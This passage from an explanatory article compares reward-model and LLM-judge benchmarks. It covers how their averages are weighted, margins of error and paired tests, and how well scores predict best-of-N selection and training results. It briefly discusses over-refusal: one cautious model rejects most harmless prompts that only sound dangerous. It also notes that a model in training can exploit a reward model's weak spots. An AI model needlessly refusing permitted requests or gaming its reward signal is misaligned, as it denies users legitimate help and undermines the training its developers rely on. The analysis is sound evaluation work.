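These estimates are rough, because many pairs in the two collections differ less in style than RM-Bench's do. But the choice between the models clearly depends on the mix, and they perform equally well when the longer response is better in about half of the pairs. A developer could estimate the mix by labelling a few hundred pairs from their own product.

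Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, although some do more harm than others. On RewardBench, the permissive UltraRM-13b was right on 18% of the dangerous prompts and 95% of the harmless ones that only sound dangerous. The cautious Qwen1.5-14B-Chat was right on 93% of the dangerous prompts and 42% of the harmless ones. If nine in ten of the prompts like these that a product received were harmless, UltraRM would be right 87% of the time and Qwen 47%. Qwen would still be the better choice if approving one dangerous answer did more than about six times as much damage as one needless refusal.

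### How each benchmark calculates its average

Every overall score depends on how much each part of the benchmark counts toward it, even if nobody set those shares with a particular use in mind. The four main benchmarks use different shares.

| Benchmark | Overall score | Effect on single items |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Average of the section scores | One chat pair counts as much as 5.5 code pairs |
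| RM-Bench | Average of four domain scores | One chat prompt counts as much as 4.1 maths prompts |
| JudgeBench | Share of all 350 pairs judged correctly | Every pair counts equally |
| RewardBench 2 | Average of six domain scores | One Ties prompt counts as much as 4.9 Focus prompts |

The tie between SOLAR and BTRM on RM-Bench depends on weighting the four domains equally. SOLAR is much better in chat (78.6% against 57.1%) and worse in maths, code and safety. Chat has only 129 of RM-Bench's 1,327 prompts but makes up a quarter of the score. If every prompt counted equally, BTRM would lead 68.2% to 63.2%.

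On JudgeBench, o3-mini at high reasoning effort has a published overall score of 80.9% across all 350 pairs. If the four categories counted equally, its score would be 86.2%, because its perfect coding score would count for more and its weaker knowledge score for less. The choice of average can also change a ranking. Llama 3.1 405B leads GPT-4o by one pair across all 350 (56.9% to 56.6%), but GPT-4o leads 59.8% to 57.4% when the categories count equally.

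The published score is the share of pairs in this set that the judge got right. The category average estimates how the judge would do if the four kinds of question were equally common. Neither is more correct, but a developer whose users mostly ask for code should look at the coding score instead of either.

RewardBench's original score includes a fifth section, Prior Sets, with about 17,200 pairs from four older preference collections. RewardBench gives this section half the weight of each other section, partly because its data is noisy and its tasks are unclear. Later papers often leave it out, which mostly benefits models trained with DPO, since many of these models did badly on Prior Sets. For example, the reward model RM-Mistral-7B leads the chatbot StableLM 2 12B by 79.3% to 77.4% when Prior Sets is included, but StableLM leads by 81.0% to 79.8% on the other four sections.

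RewardBench 2 scores can also differ depending on which domains the average includes. Yue and colleagues averaged five of the six domains, leaving out Ties. In Malik and colleagues' published results, Claude Opus 4 scores higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet over all six domains (76.5% to 75.4%) but lower without Ties (75.0% to 77.0%).

Yue's team also tested only on prompts they hadn't used to develop their guidance, 60 in Precise Instruction Following and 395 in Focus. Each group makes up a fifth of the average, so one instruction-following prompt counts as much as 6.6 Focus prompts. This is sensible for their experiment, which compares set-ups on the same prompts, but it makes their averages hard to compare with those on the official leaderboard.

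### One reward model on four benchmarks

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B is one of the few models with published scores on all four benchmarks. Its RewardBench score of 92.5% comes from its developers' report, *Skywork-Reward* (2024), and its other scores come from the papers that introduced the other three benchmarks. The last column shows each score adjusted for chance, so that guessing scores 0.

| Benchmark | Score (%) | Chance level (%) | Adjusted score |
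|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.5 | 50 | 0.85 |
| RewardBench 2 | 73.1 | 25 | 0.64 |
| RM-Bench | 70.1 | 50 | 0.40 |
| JudgeBench | 62.3 | 50 | 0.25 |

This model's unadjusted scores on RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench are similar, but after the adjustment for chance it does much better on RewardBench 2. The adjustment probably still understates the difference, because if the scores follow bell curves, 73% on sets of four corresponds to about 87% on pairs, not far below the model's RewardBench score. The Ties domain has no simple chance level, but leaving it out hardly changes the result.

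The scores by subject are more informative than the overall scores. In safety, the model scored 90.6% on RewardBench, 93.3% on RewardBench 2 and 95.7% on RM-Bench. JudgeBench has no safety pairs. Without safety, the model's RM-Bench average falls from 70.1% to 61.5%, almost the same as its JudgeBench score. So for this model, RM-Bench looks easier than JudgeBench only because safety counts for a quarter of the RM-Bench average. The remaining scores are similar partly by coincidence, since style causes many of the model's errors on RM-Bench but few on JudgeBench.

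The largest change is in code. The model scored 96.2% on RewardBench's Reasoning section, where maths and code count equally, so it must have got at least 92.4% of the code pairs right. On RM-Bench's code prompts it scored 54.5%, although the programming tasks in both benchmarks come from the same dataset, HumanEvalPack.

Style bias can explain only part of this drop. The model's Hard score in code was 30.7%, so its Easy and Normal scores averaged about 66%, still far below 92%. Differences in the wrong programs probably account for much of the rest. RewardBench uses programs with a planted bug, while RM-Bench uses GPT-4o's own failed attempts, whose errors may be harder to recognise. The reward model may also have seen pairs like RewardBench's during training. The published scores aren't enough to separate these two explanations.

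Skywork's 92.5% is an average over four sections, without Prior Sets. Over the same four sections, the reward model ArmoRM scores 90.8%, so Skywork leads by 1.7 points. ArmoRM's published score of 89.0% includes Prior Sets, and comparing it with Skywork's 92.5% would overstate the lead as 3.5 points. *Skywork-Reward* also reports 95.5% for an 8B model, but this is a different version, trained after its developers revised the data, and its score shouldn't go in a table with the other three.

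### How judges change rank between benchmarks

Norman and colleagues also ranked their 21 judges on each benchmark by Cohen's kappa. The paper gives the largest change in rank as 14 places in some passages and 15 in others. Calculating the ranks from the published kappas gives 15 places, for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Judge | Rank on MT-Bench | Rank on JudgeBench | Rank on RewardBench | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
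| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 20 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13 | 8 | 2 | 11 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 16 | 15 | 16 | 1 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17 | 5 | 10 | 12 |

Eleven of the 21 judges change rank by at least four places between two of the benchmarks. By the paper's own numbers, Claude Opus 4.6 is fourth on RewardBench, with a kappa 0.001 below third place, although the paper states that Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro are both in the top three on all three benchmarks.

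These judges rank in much the same order on JudgeBench and RewardBench, even though many score 10 or 20 points lower on JudgeBench. Their order on MT-Bench is less similar. A rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Calculated from the published ranks, it is 0.89 between JudgeBench and RewardBench, but only about 0.5 between MT-Bench and either of them.

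Norman and colleagues say the ranks change because the benchmarks measure different things and because the judges' scores on MT-Bench are close together. Judges ranked next to each other on MT-Bench differ in kappa by only about 0.7 points on average, compared with three points on JudgeBench, so a handful of verdicts can move a judge several places.

Rankings also depend on the measure used. On MT-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4 ranks 6th by accuracy but 13th by kappa, probably because kappa includes the comparisons that people called a tie. By accuracy, Llama 3.3 70B falls from 7th on MT-Bench to 19th on JudgeBench, a drop of 12 places instead of 15.

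### Which differences are larger than chance

Norman's team published no margins of error for these scores. They describe their agreement figures as statistics for a whole population, not estimates from a sample. This is reasonable if the question is only how a judge did on these 350 JudgeBench pairs. But a developer wants to know how the judge would do on other pairs like them, and for that purpose the 350 pairs are a sample. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary from one such sample to another. For an accuracy $a$ on $n$ pairs it is

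$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

The standard error is 2.1 points for a score of 80% on all 350 pairs and 7.7 points for a score of 50% on the 42 coding pairs. About 95% of the time, a score falls within two standard errors of the judge's true accuracy on such pairs. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 50% in coding, so its true accuracy there could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%.

The standard error formula fails for perfect scores. It gives a standard error of zero for o3-mini, which judged all 42 coding pairs correctly, but a judge that is right 93% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 42 right.

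It also assumes that the items are independent. RM-Bench has nearly 12,000 comparisons, but each prompt produces nine of them, and a model that misses an error in one will probably miss it in others. The safe approach is to count prompts instead of comparisons, which gives Skywork's 70.1% average a standard error of at most about 1.4 points. In the results from Liu and colleagues, the next two models scored 70.0% and 69.5%, so Skywork's first place means very little. Their Hard scores differ much more (46.6%, 53.0% and 56.1%), and Skywork's is the lowest.

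### Comparing two judges on the same pairs

Suppose judge A gets 287 of 350 pairs right (82%) and judge B gets 273 right (78%). If they had judged different pairs, the four-point difference would have a standard error of about three points, so it could easily be due to chance.

Because both judges scored the same pairs, a paired test can be more precise. It leaves out the pairs that both got right or both got wrong, since those don't favour either judge. If the judges were equally good, each would get about half of the remaining pairs right. The table shows two ways the same scores could arise.

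| Pairs on which only one judge was right | Only A right | Only B right | Probability of a split at least this uneven by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 19 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 57 | 43 | 19% |

In the first case, A is almost certainly the better judge on pairs like these, but in the second, the evidence for this is weak. Both cases produce the same overall scores, so a table of percentages can't show which one applies.

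Sometimes, however, the percentages alone show that a lead isn't statistically significant. If judge A leads judge B by five pairs, the most favourable case for A is that A alone was right on five pairs and B alone on none. Five fair coin flips would all land the same way 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. A lead of five pairs or fewer therefore can't pass a paired test at that threshold, whatever the individual verdicts were. The smallest lead that could pass is six pairs, which is 1.7 percentage points on the full JudgeBench set but 14 on its coding pairs.

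By this rule, no paired test could separate Gemini 3.1 Pro from Claude Opus 4.6 on JudgeBench, because their accuracies differ by about three pairs. When the 21 judges are ranked by accuracy, at least 14 of the 20 gaps between neighbours are also too small for such a test to detect, so the benchmark can sort the judges into broad groups but can't put them all in order.

Llama 3.3 70B and MiniMax M2.7 have the two largest changes in rank between MT-Bench and JudgeBench. On MT-Bench, Llama scores 84.1% and MiniMax scores 82.8%. With roughly 1,900 comparisons left after excluding ties, the difference of 1.3 points is about as large as its standard error. A paired test would be more precise, but even if exactly one model was right on only a tenth of the comparisons, the difference would still be less than two standard errors. On JudgeBench, MiniMax leads by 20 points, more than six times the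 standard error. The results therefore show that MiniMax is much better at finding errors, but the MT-Bench difference is too small to show which model is better at predicting preferences.

A paired test needs each judge's verdict on each pair, but most papers publish only totals. Norman's team has promised to release its individual verdicts. Such data already exist for RewardBench. Lambert and colleagues released their reward models' scores for individual responses, and AIMS's *RewardBench*, a database page from a Stanford lab, has item-level results for 118 models. The page lists 2,733 items instead of the usual 2,985, so totals calculated from it may not match the published ones.

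Long rankings can also show differences that are due to chance. With 21 judges there are 210 possible comparisons, and if all the judges were equally good, about ten of these would still show a significant difference at the 5% level. The top score also tends to be too high. If all 21 judges had a true accuracy of 80%, and their errors on 350 response pairs were independent, the best of them would score about 84% on average. Judges that see the same pairs tend to make some of the same errors, so the real effect is smaller, but a narrow lead among many judges is still weak evidence that the top judge is the best.

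### A procedure for reading a table of judge scores

Suppose a developer needs a judge for a product that answers equal numbers of maths and coding questions. In the JudgeBench results from Tan and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 65.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.3%. The same steps apply to newer models.

1. **Check that the scores are comparable.** The judges need the same items, instructions, scoring rule and chance level, and the table should name the exact version of each model. Here both judges had the same prompt and saw every pair in both orders.
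2. **Find out how the average works.** JudgeBench counts every pair equally, so maths and coding make up only 28% of the overall score.
3. **Choose the weights before looking at the category scores.** Otherwise it is tempting to pick the weights that favour a preferred judge. This product needs half maths and half coding, or more weight on whichever kind of mistake does more damage.
4. **Recalculate the score.** In maths and coding, o1-mini scored 82.1% and 78.6%, while Claude scored 66.1% and 64.3%. With equal weights, o1-mini leads by 80.4% to 65.2%.
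5. **Convert the lead into pairs.** Overall, o1-mini leads by five pairs, too few for any paired test to confirm. In maths and coding together it leads by 15 of 98.
6. **Compare the lead with its standard error.** The 15-point lead has a standard error of about six points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the individual verdicts are available, a paired test is better.
7. **Treat judges that remain close as tied.** For a product that answers only knowledge questions, Claude's lead of six pairs out of 154 would be well within the margin of error, and the developer could choose by price or speed.

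## What benchmark scores predict about use

Reward models are mainly used for best-of-N selection and training, but benchmarks don't test either use directly. They only test whether a model can identify the better response among a few prepared ones. To find out how well benchmark scores predict results in use, researchers select or train with several reward models and compare the results with the models' scores. They usually report the correlation between the two, which is negative if higher-scoring models tend to do worse.

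### Why accuracy on fixed pairs may not carry over

Best-of-N selection is harder when fewer of the N responses are correct. Suppose a reward model scores the correct response above the incorrect one in 90% of pairs, and its rewards for correct and incorrect responses follow bell curves of equal width. If eight of 16 responses are correct, the model will pick a correct one about 98% of the time. If only one is correct, the model will pick it about 53% of the time.

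Extra samples can make the choice worse, since each one may be a wrong response with some feature that the reward model overrates. Frick and colleagues saw this in the coding part of PPE, where many reward models picked worse programs once there were many samples.

In training, the reward model's mistakes also change the language model. With proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training algorithm, the language model keeps writing new responses for the reward model to score, while a penalty limits how far it moves from its starting point. After many rounds, its responses may still look quite different from any in a benchmark. If a reward model gives almost the same reward to every response, the algorithm gets little training signal, even if the reward model ranks them correctly.

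### Best-of-16 results for 113 reward models

Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between 113 reward models' RewardBench 2 scores and their average results in best-of-16 selection on seven tests. The open chatbot Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 responses to each prompt from the tests, which covered maths, coding, reasoning, factual knowledge, instruction following and general chat. Each reward model picked the response it scored highest, and the team graded the picks.

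If the 113 models were unrelated, the margin of error would run from about 0.82 to 0.91. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because Malik's team trained many reward models that differ only slightly. Still, this figure is based on far more models than any other in this section.

Scores in the Factuality domain correlated most strongly with the results. Maths scores predicted results in maths and coding well, while Focus and Ties scores were weaker predictors overall.

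Part of the 0.87 correlation comes from the wide range in model quality. Among the 17 reward models for which Malik's team published detailed results, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 results is 0.91, but it falls to 0.65 without the three very weak models. A developer choosing among decent reward models should expect a correlation closer to 0.65. For example, a reward model trained only on the Skywork collection scored 67.1% on RewardBench 2, seven points more than one trained only on the Tülu collection, but it scored lower in best-of-16 selection, 50.0 to 53.6. Its score on the Focus subset contributed a lot to its high RewardBench 2 average.

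The result also depends on the chatbot that wrote the responses. Malik and colleagues tried stronger chatbots, but these got so many of their 16 responses right that the choice of reward model mattered less. They therefore used a weaker chatbot, so the 0.87 may not hold for stronger ones.

### How a judge can look good and choose badly

A benchmark can rank reward models correctly even if all of them choose poorly. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much a single judge gains over a random choice. For each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, GPT-5 graded four responses separately from 0 to 100. Two responses came from the same version of Llama 3.3 70B, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. Each response also had a reference score, which was treated as its true quality.

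Over all responses, the correlation between GPT-5's grades and the reference scores was 0.47, which many developers would find acceptable. Landesberg then calculated the recovery, which compares the average quality of the judge's picks with that of random picks and of the best possible picks:

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{\text{judge's picks} - \text{random picks}}{\text{best picks} - \text{random picks}}$$

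GPT-5 recovered only 21% of the possible gain. It picked the best response for 31.6% of the prompts, when guessing would give about 25%.

An invented example with three prompts shows how this can happen. Each cell gives a response's true quality, followed by the judge's grade.

| Prompt | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | 95 / 90 | 93 / 90 | 91 / 95 |
| History question | 70 / 65 | 64 / 70 | 61 / 65 |
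| Difficult proof | 40 / 30 | 30 / 30 | 26 / 30 |

The judge correctly orders all 27 pairs of responses to different prompts, and the overall correlation is 0.98. But best-of-3 selection only compares responses to the same prompt. The judge picks the worst response to the sum and the second best to the history question, and has to choose at random for the proof. Its picks have an average quality of 62.3, compared with 63.3 for random picks and 68.3 for the best responses. The judge's scores reflect which prompts are hard, which doesn't help it choose between responses to the same prompt.

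GPT-5's grades showed a milder form of the same pattern. About 74% of the variance in its grades, and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, was between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. When Landesberg removed each prompt's average, the correlation fell from 0.47 to 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different grades, so it gave the same grade to both responses in 67% of the pairs.

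Easy pairs can also make a judge look more skilled than it is. Landesberg added a fifth response to each prompt, written by a model told to be unhelpful. The overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67%, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the other four apart. Leaving out ties, it was right on 98% of the pairs that included the unhelpful response and 68% of the others. It would score 83% on a benchmark with equal numbers of both kinds. RewardBench's Chat section probably overstates a judge's skill because it mostly pairs responses from a strong chatbot with those from a much weaker one.

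Even a benchmark with four responses per prompt can be much easier than real selection. In another of Landesberg's tests, with four candidates per prompt, recovery was 87% on 300 prompts from RewardBench 2 but 32% on 512 maths prompts from PPE. The PPE responses are ordinary attempts by one model at the same question, as in best-of-N selection.

Landesberg also compared five judges on a shared sample of about 500 Chatbot Arena prompts.

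| Judge | Correlation, all responses | Correlation within prompts | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6 |

The overall correlation ranks the five judges in the same order as recovery does, while the correlation within prompts swaps two of them. So an overall correlation can still help to choose between judges tested on the same responses, but it is a misleading measure of how much the chosen judge will improve the output.

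The low recovery may be partly due to the reference scores, which Landesberg took as given from an earlier project. Two of the four responses came from the same model with the same instructions, so many of the differences between those two may be noise that no judge could predict. But recovery was also low on the maths prompts from PPE, which have checkable answers.

Asking GPT-5 to compare two responses instead of grading each one separately raised recovery from 21% to 61% on 7,000 pairs, mainly because it rarely called a tie. With four responses, the evidence is mixed. When GPT-4.1-mini compared every response with every other on 100 prompts, its recovery fell from 26% to 12%, and it used more than twice as many tokens. GPT-5's recovery fell from 80% to 69% on 40 prompts. But its 80% when grading each response separately is so far from its 21% on the 7,000 pairs that this small sample can't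 show which method is better.

### Training experiments with four and nine reward models

Liu and colleagues studied four reward models trained on different preference data, and four chatbots that other researchers had trained with those models using PPO. The reward models' RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the chatbots' results in maths, code and safety (p = 0.07). For RewardBench scores, the correlation was 0.21 (p = 0.51). The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if scores and results were unrelated, and neither p-value is below the usual 5% threshold.

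The evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. The p-values are consistent with a calculation on 12 data points, which four reward models and three kinds of task would give. Three results from one reward model aren't independent, so the effective sample is closer to four. Liu's team also used Hard accuracy for maths and safety but Normal accuracy for code, because answers to coding tasks tend to have a similar style. Such choices can inflate a correlation even when there is a good reason for them. The difference between the correlations of 0.55 and 0.21 could easily be chance.

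In the same study, chatbots also depended less on length and formatting when their reward model had a higher Hard score in chat. RM-Bench should predict this, but the study compared only four models, which would fall in this order by chance one time in 24.

Frick's team ran a larger experiment with nine popular, high-scoring reward models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them. For each prompt, the response a reward model scored highest became the chosen response, and a response at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The team then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared these nine chatbots and three others without this training, not knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes.

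Llama scored 1216 on Arena after training with the best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, up from 1178 before this training. Four of the nine reward models gave no improvement, and the lowest score was 1172. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points. The 44-point gap between the highest and lowest scores means the top chatbot would win about 56% of votes against the bottom one.

Among these nine reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores of the chatbots trained with them. For example, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scores higher on RewardBench than ArmoRM, but its chatbot scored 1176 in the Arena and ArmoRM's scored 1189. Frick's team chose only models with high RewardBench scores, and a weak relationship is hard to see in such a narrow range. This can explain a correlation near zero, but a negative one needs another cause, such as chance or developers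 tuning their models to RewardBench.

PPE's own measures did better. The best of them, accuracy on single human votes, had a correlation of 0.77, but a reward model's ability to rank 20 chatbots in the same order as the voters had almost no relationship with training results. Five of the nine models show the difference. Their figures are for hard prompts and come from LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a shorter account of the same study.

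| Reward model | Accuracy on votes (%) | Rank correlation for chatbots | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 0.91 | 1209 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 0.69 | 1200 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 0.95 | 1173 |

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B was the best of the nine at ranking chatbots and the worst at predicting single votes. Its mistakes on single votes must largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but training uses each comparison separately. LMArena therefore suggests choosing a reward model for training by its accuracy on single votes, and a judge for comparing chatbots by its rank correlation.

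A reward model's score in its weakest category also predicted the Arena scores better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that this is because a language model in training can exploit any weak spot. That is plausible, but with nine models, even a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also checked more than 70 combinations of measure and category against the same nine results, so the highest correlations are probably inflated. PPE also had an advantage because most of the training prompts came from the same collection of Chatbot Arena conversations as its votes.

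### Seventeen training runs with PPO

Malik's team used each of the 17 reward models above to train the chatbot Tülu 3 8B SFT with PPO. Before this training, the chatbot averaged 54.1 over nine tests. A version trained with DPO on the Tülu preference data averaged 60.3. The table groups the reward models by their relationship to the chatbot.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 (%) | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
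|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same lineage, very weak | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same lineage, different prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

In the first group, the benchmark scores span almost 19 points, but the training results differ by only 1.2. The reward model with the lowest score produced a slightly better chatbot than the one with the highest. Once a matching reward model was reasonably good, a higher score didn't improve the results further. The team reported the best checkpoint from each run, which may hide some differences, because a weaker reward model could do more damage if training went on too long.

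The three reward models with the highest scores gave some of the worst results. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own chatbot, rather than from a Tulu model. Both come from the same base model, so they differ only in their later training. Malik's team tried a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting point, but the gap remained.

In the best-of-16 test, these three reward models chose best among responses from the same Tulu 3 8B SFT, so poor judgment of the chatbot's initial responses can't easily explain this failure. Something must go wrong as the chatbot changes during training, or the size of the rewards may be unsuitable even though their order is good. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

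The evidence for the lineage effect comes from three reward models and one chatbot, and the effect may be specific to PPO. In the DPO experiment by Frick's team, InternLM2-7B-Reward produced the third-best of the nine chatbots, even though it comes from a different developer's model family than Llama. With DPO, the reward model ranks a fixed set of responses once and does not score what the chatbot writes later.

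### Which benchmark suits which use

Malik's team also ran the 17 reward models on RM-Bench, PPE and the first RewardBench. The table gives correlations calculated from the published results without the three very weak models.

| Benchmark | Correlation with best-of-16 results | Correlation with PPO results |
|---|---|---|
| PPE, human votes | 0.88 | −0.29 |
| PPE, correctness labels | 0.85 | −0.72 |
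| RM-Bench | 0.81 | −0.72 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| RewardBench | 0.43 | −0.81 |

Scores on all five benchmarks correlate positively with performance in best-of-N selection, and the first RewardBench seems to be the least predictive. The order of the other four is uncertain because, with only 14 closely related models, a correlation of 0.65 could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

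The negative correlations with PPO results come from the five mismatched models, which have high benchmark scores but poor training results, so they don't mean that better reward models are harmful. Including the three very weak models changes the correlation for RewardBench 2 from −0.72 to +0.72. Developers can therefore use a benchmark to rule out very bad reward models for PPO, but not to pick the best of the decent ones. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model, instead of using the finished reward model.

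None of these studies tested JudgeBench. Both responses in each of its pairs are attempts by one model at the same hard question, much as in best-of-N selection, so it should be a useful guide there. But it has no open-ended requests, so it can't show how a judge would choose between two good emails. The training experiments used only reward models to train chatbots with 8 or 13 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about training a much larger model with an LLM judge.

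A developer can test best-of-N selection directly with a few hundred prompts from the product, several responses to each from the language model in use, and a check or human rating for every response. The recovery on this set measures how much the judge improves the output, and the developer can run a second judge on the same responses for comparison. Training has no equally easy test, so the safest check is a short training run with each reward model still under consideration.
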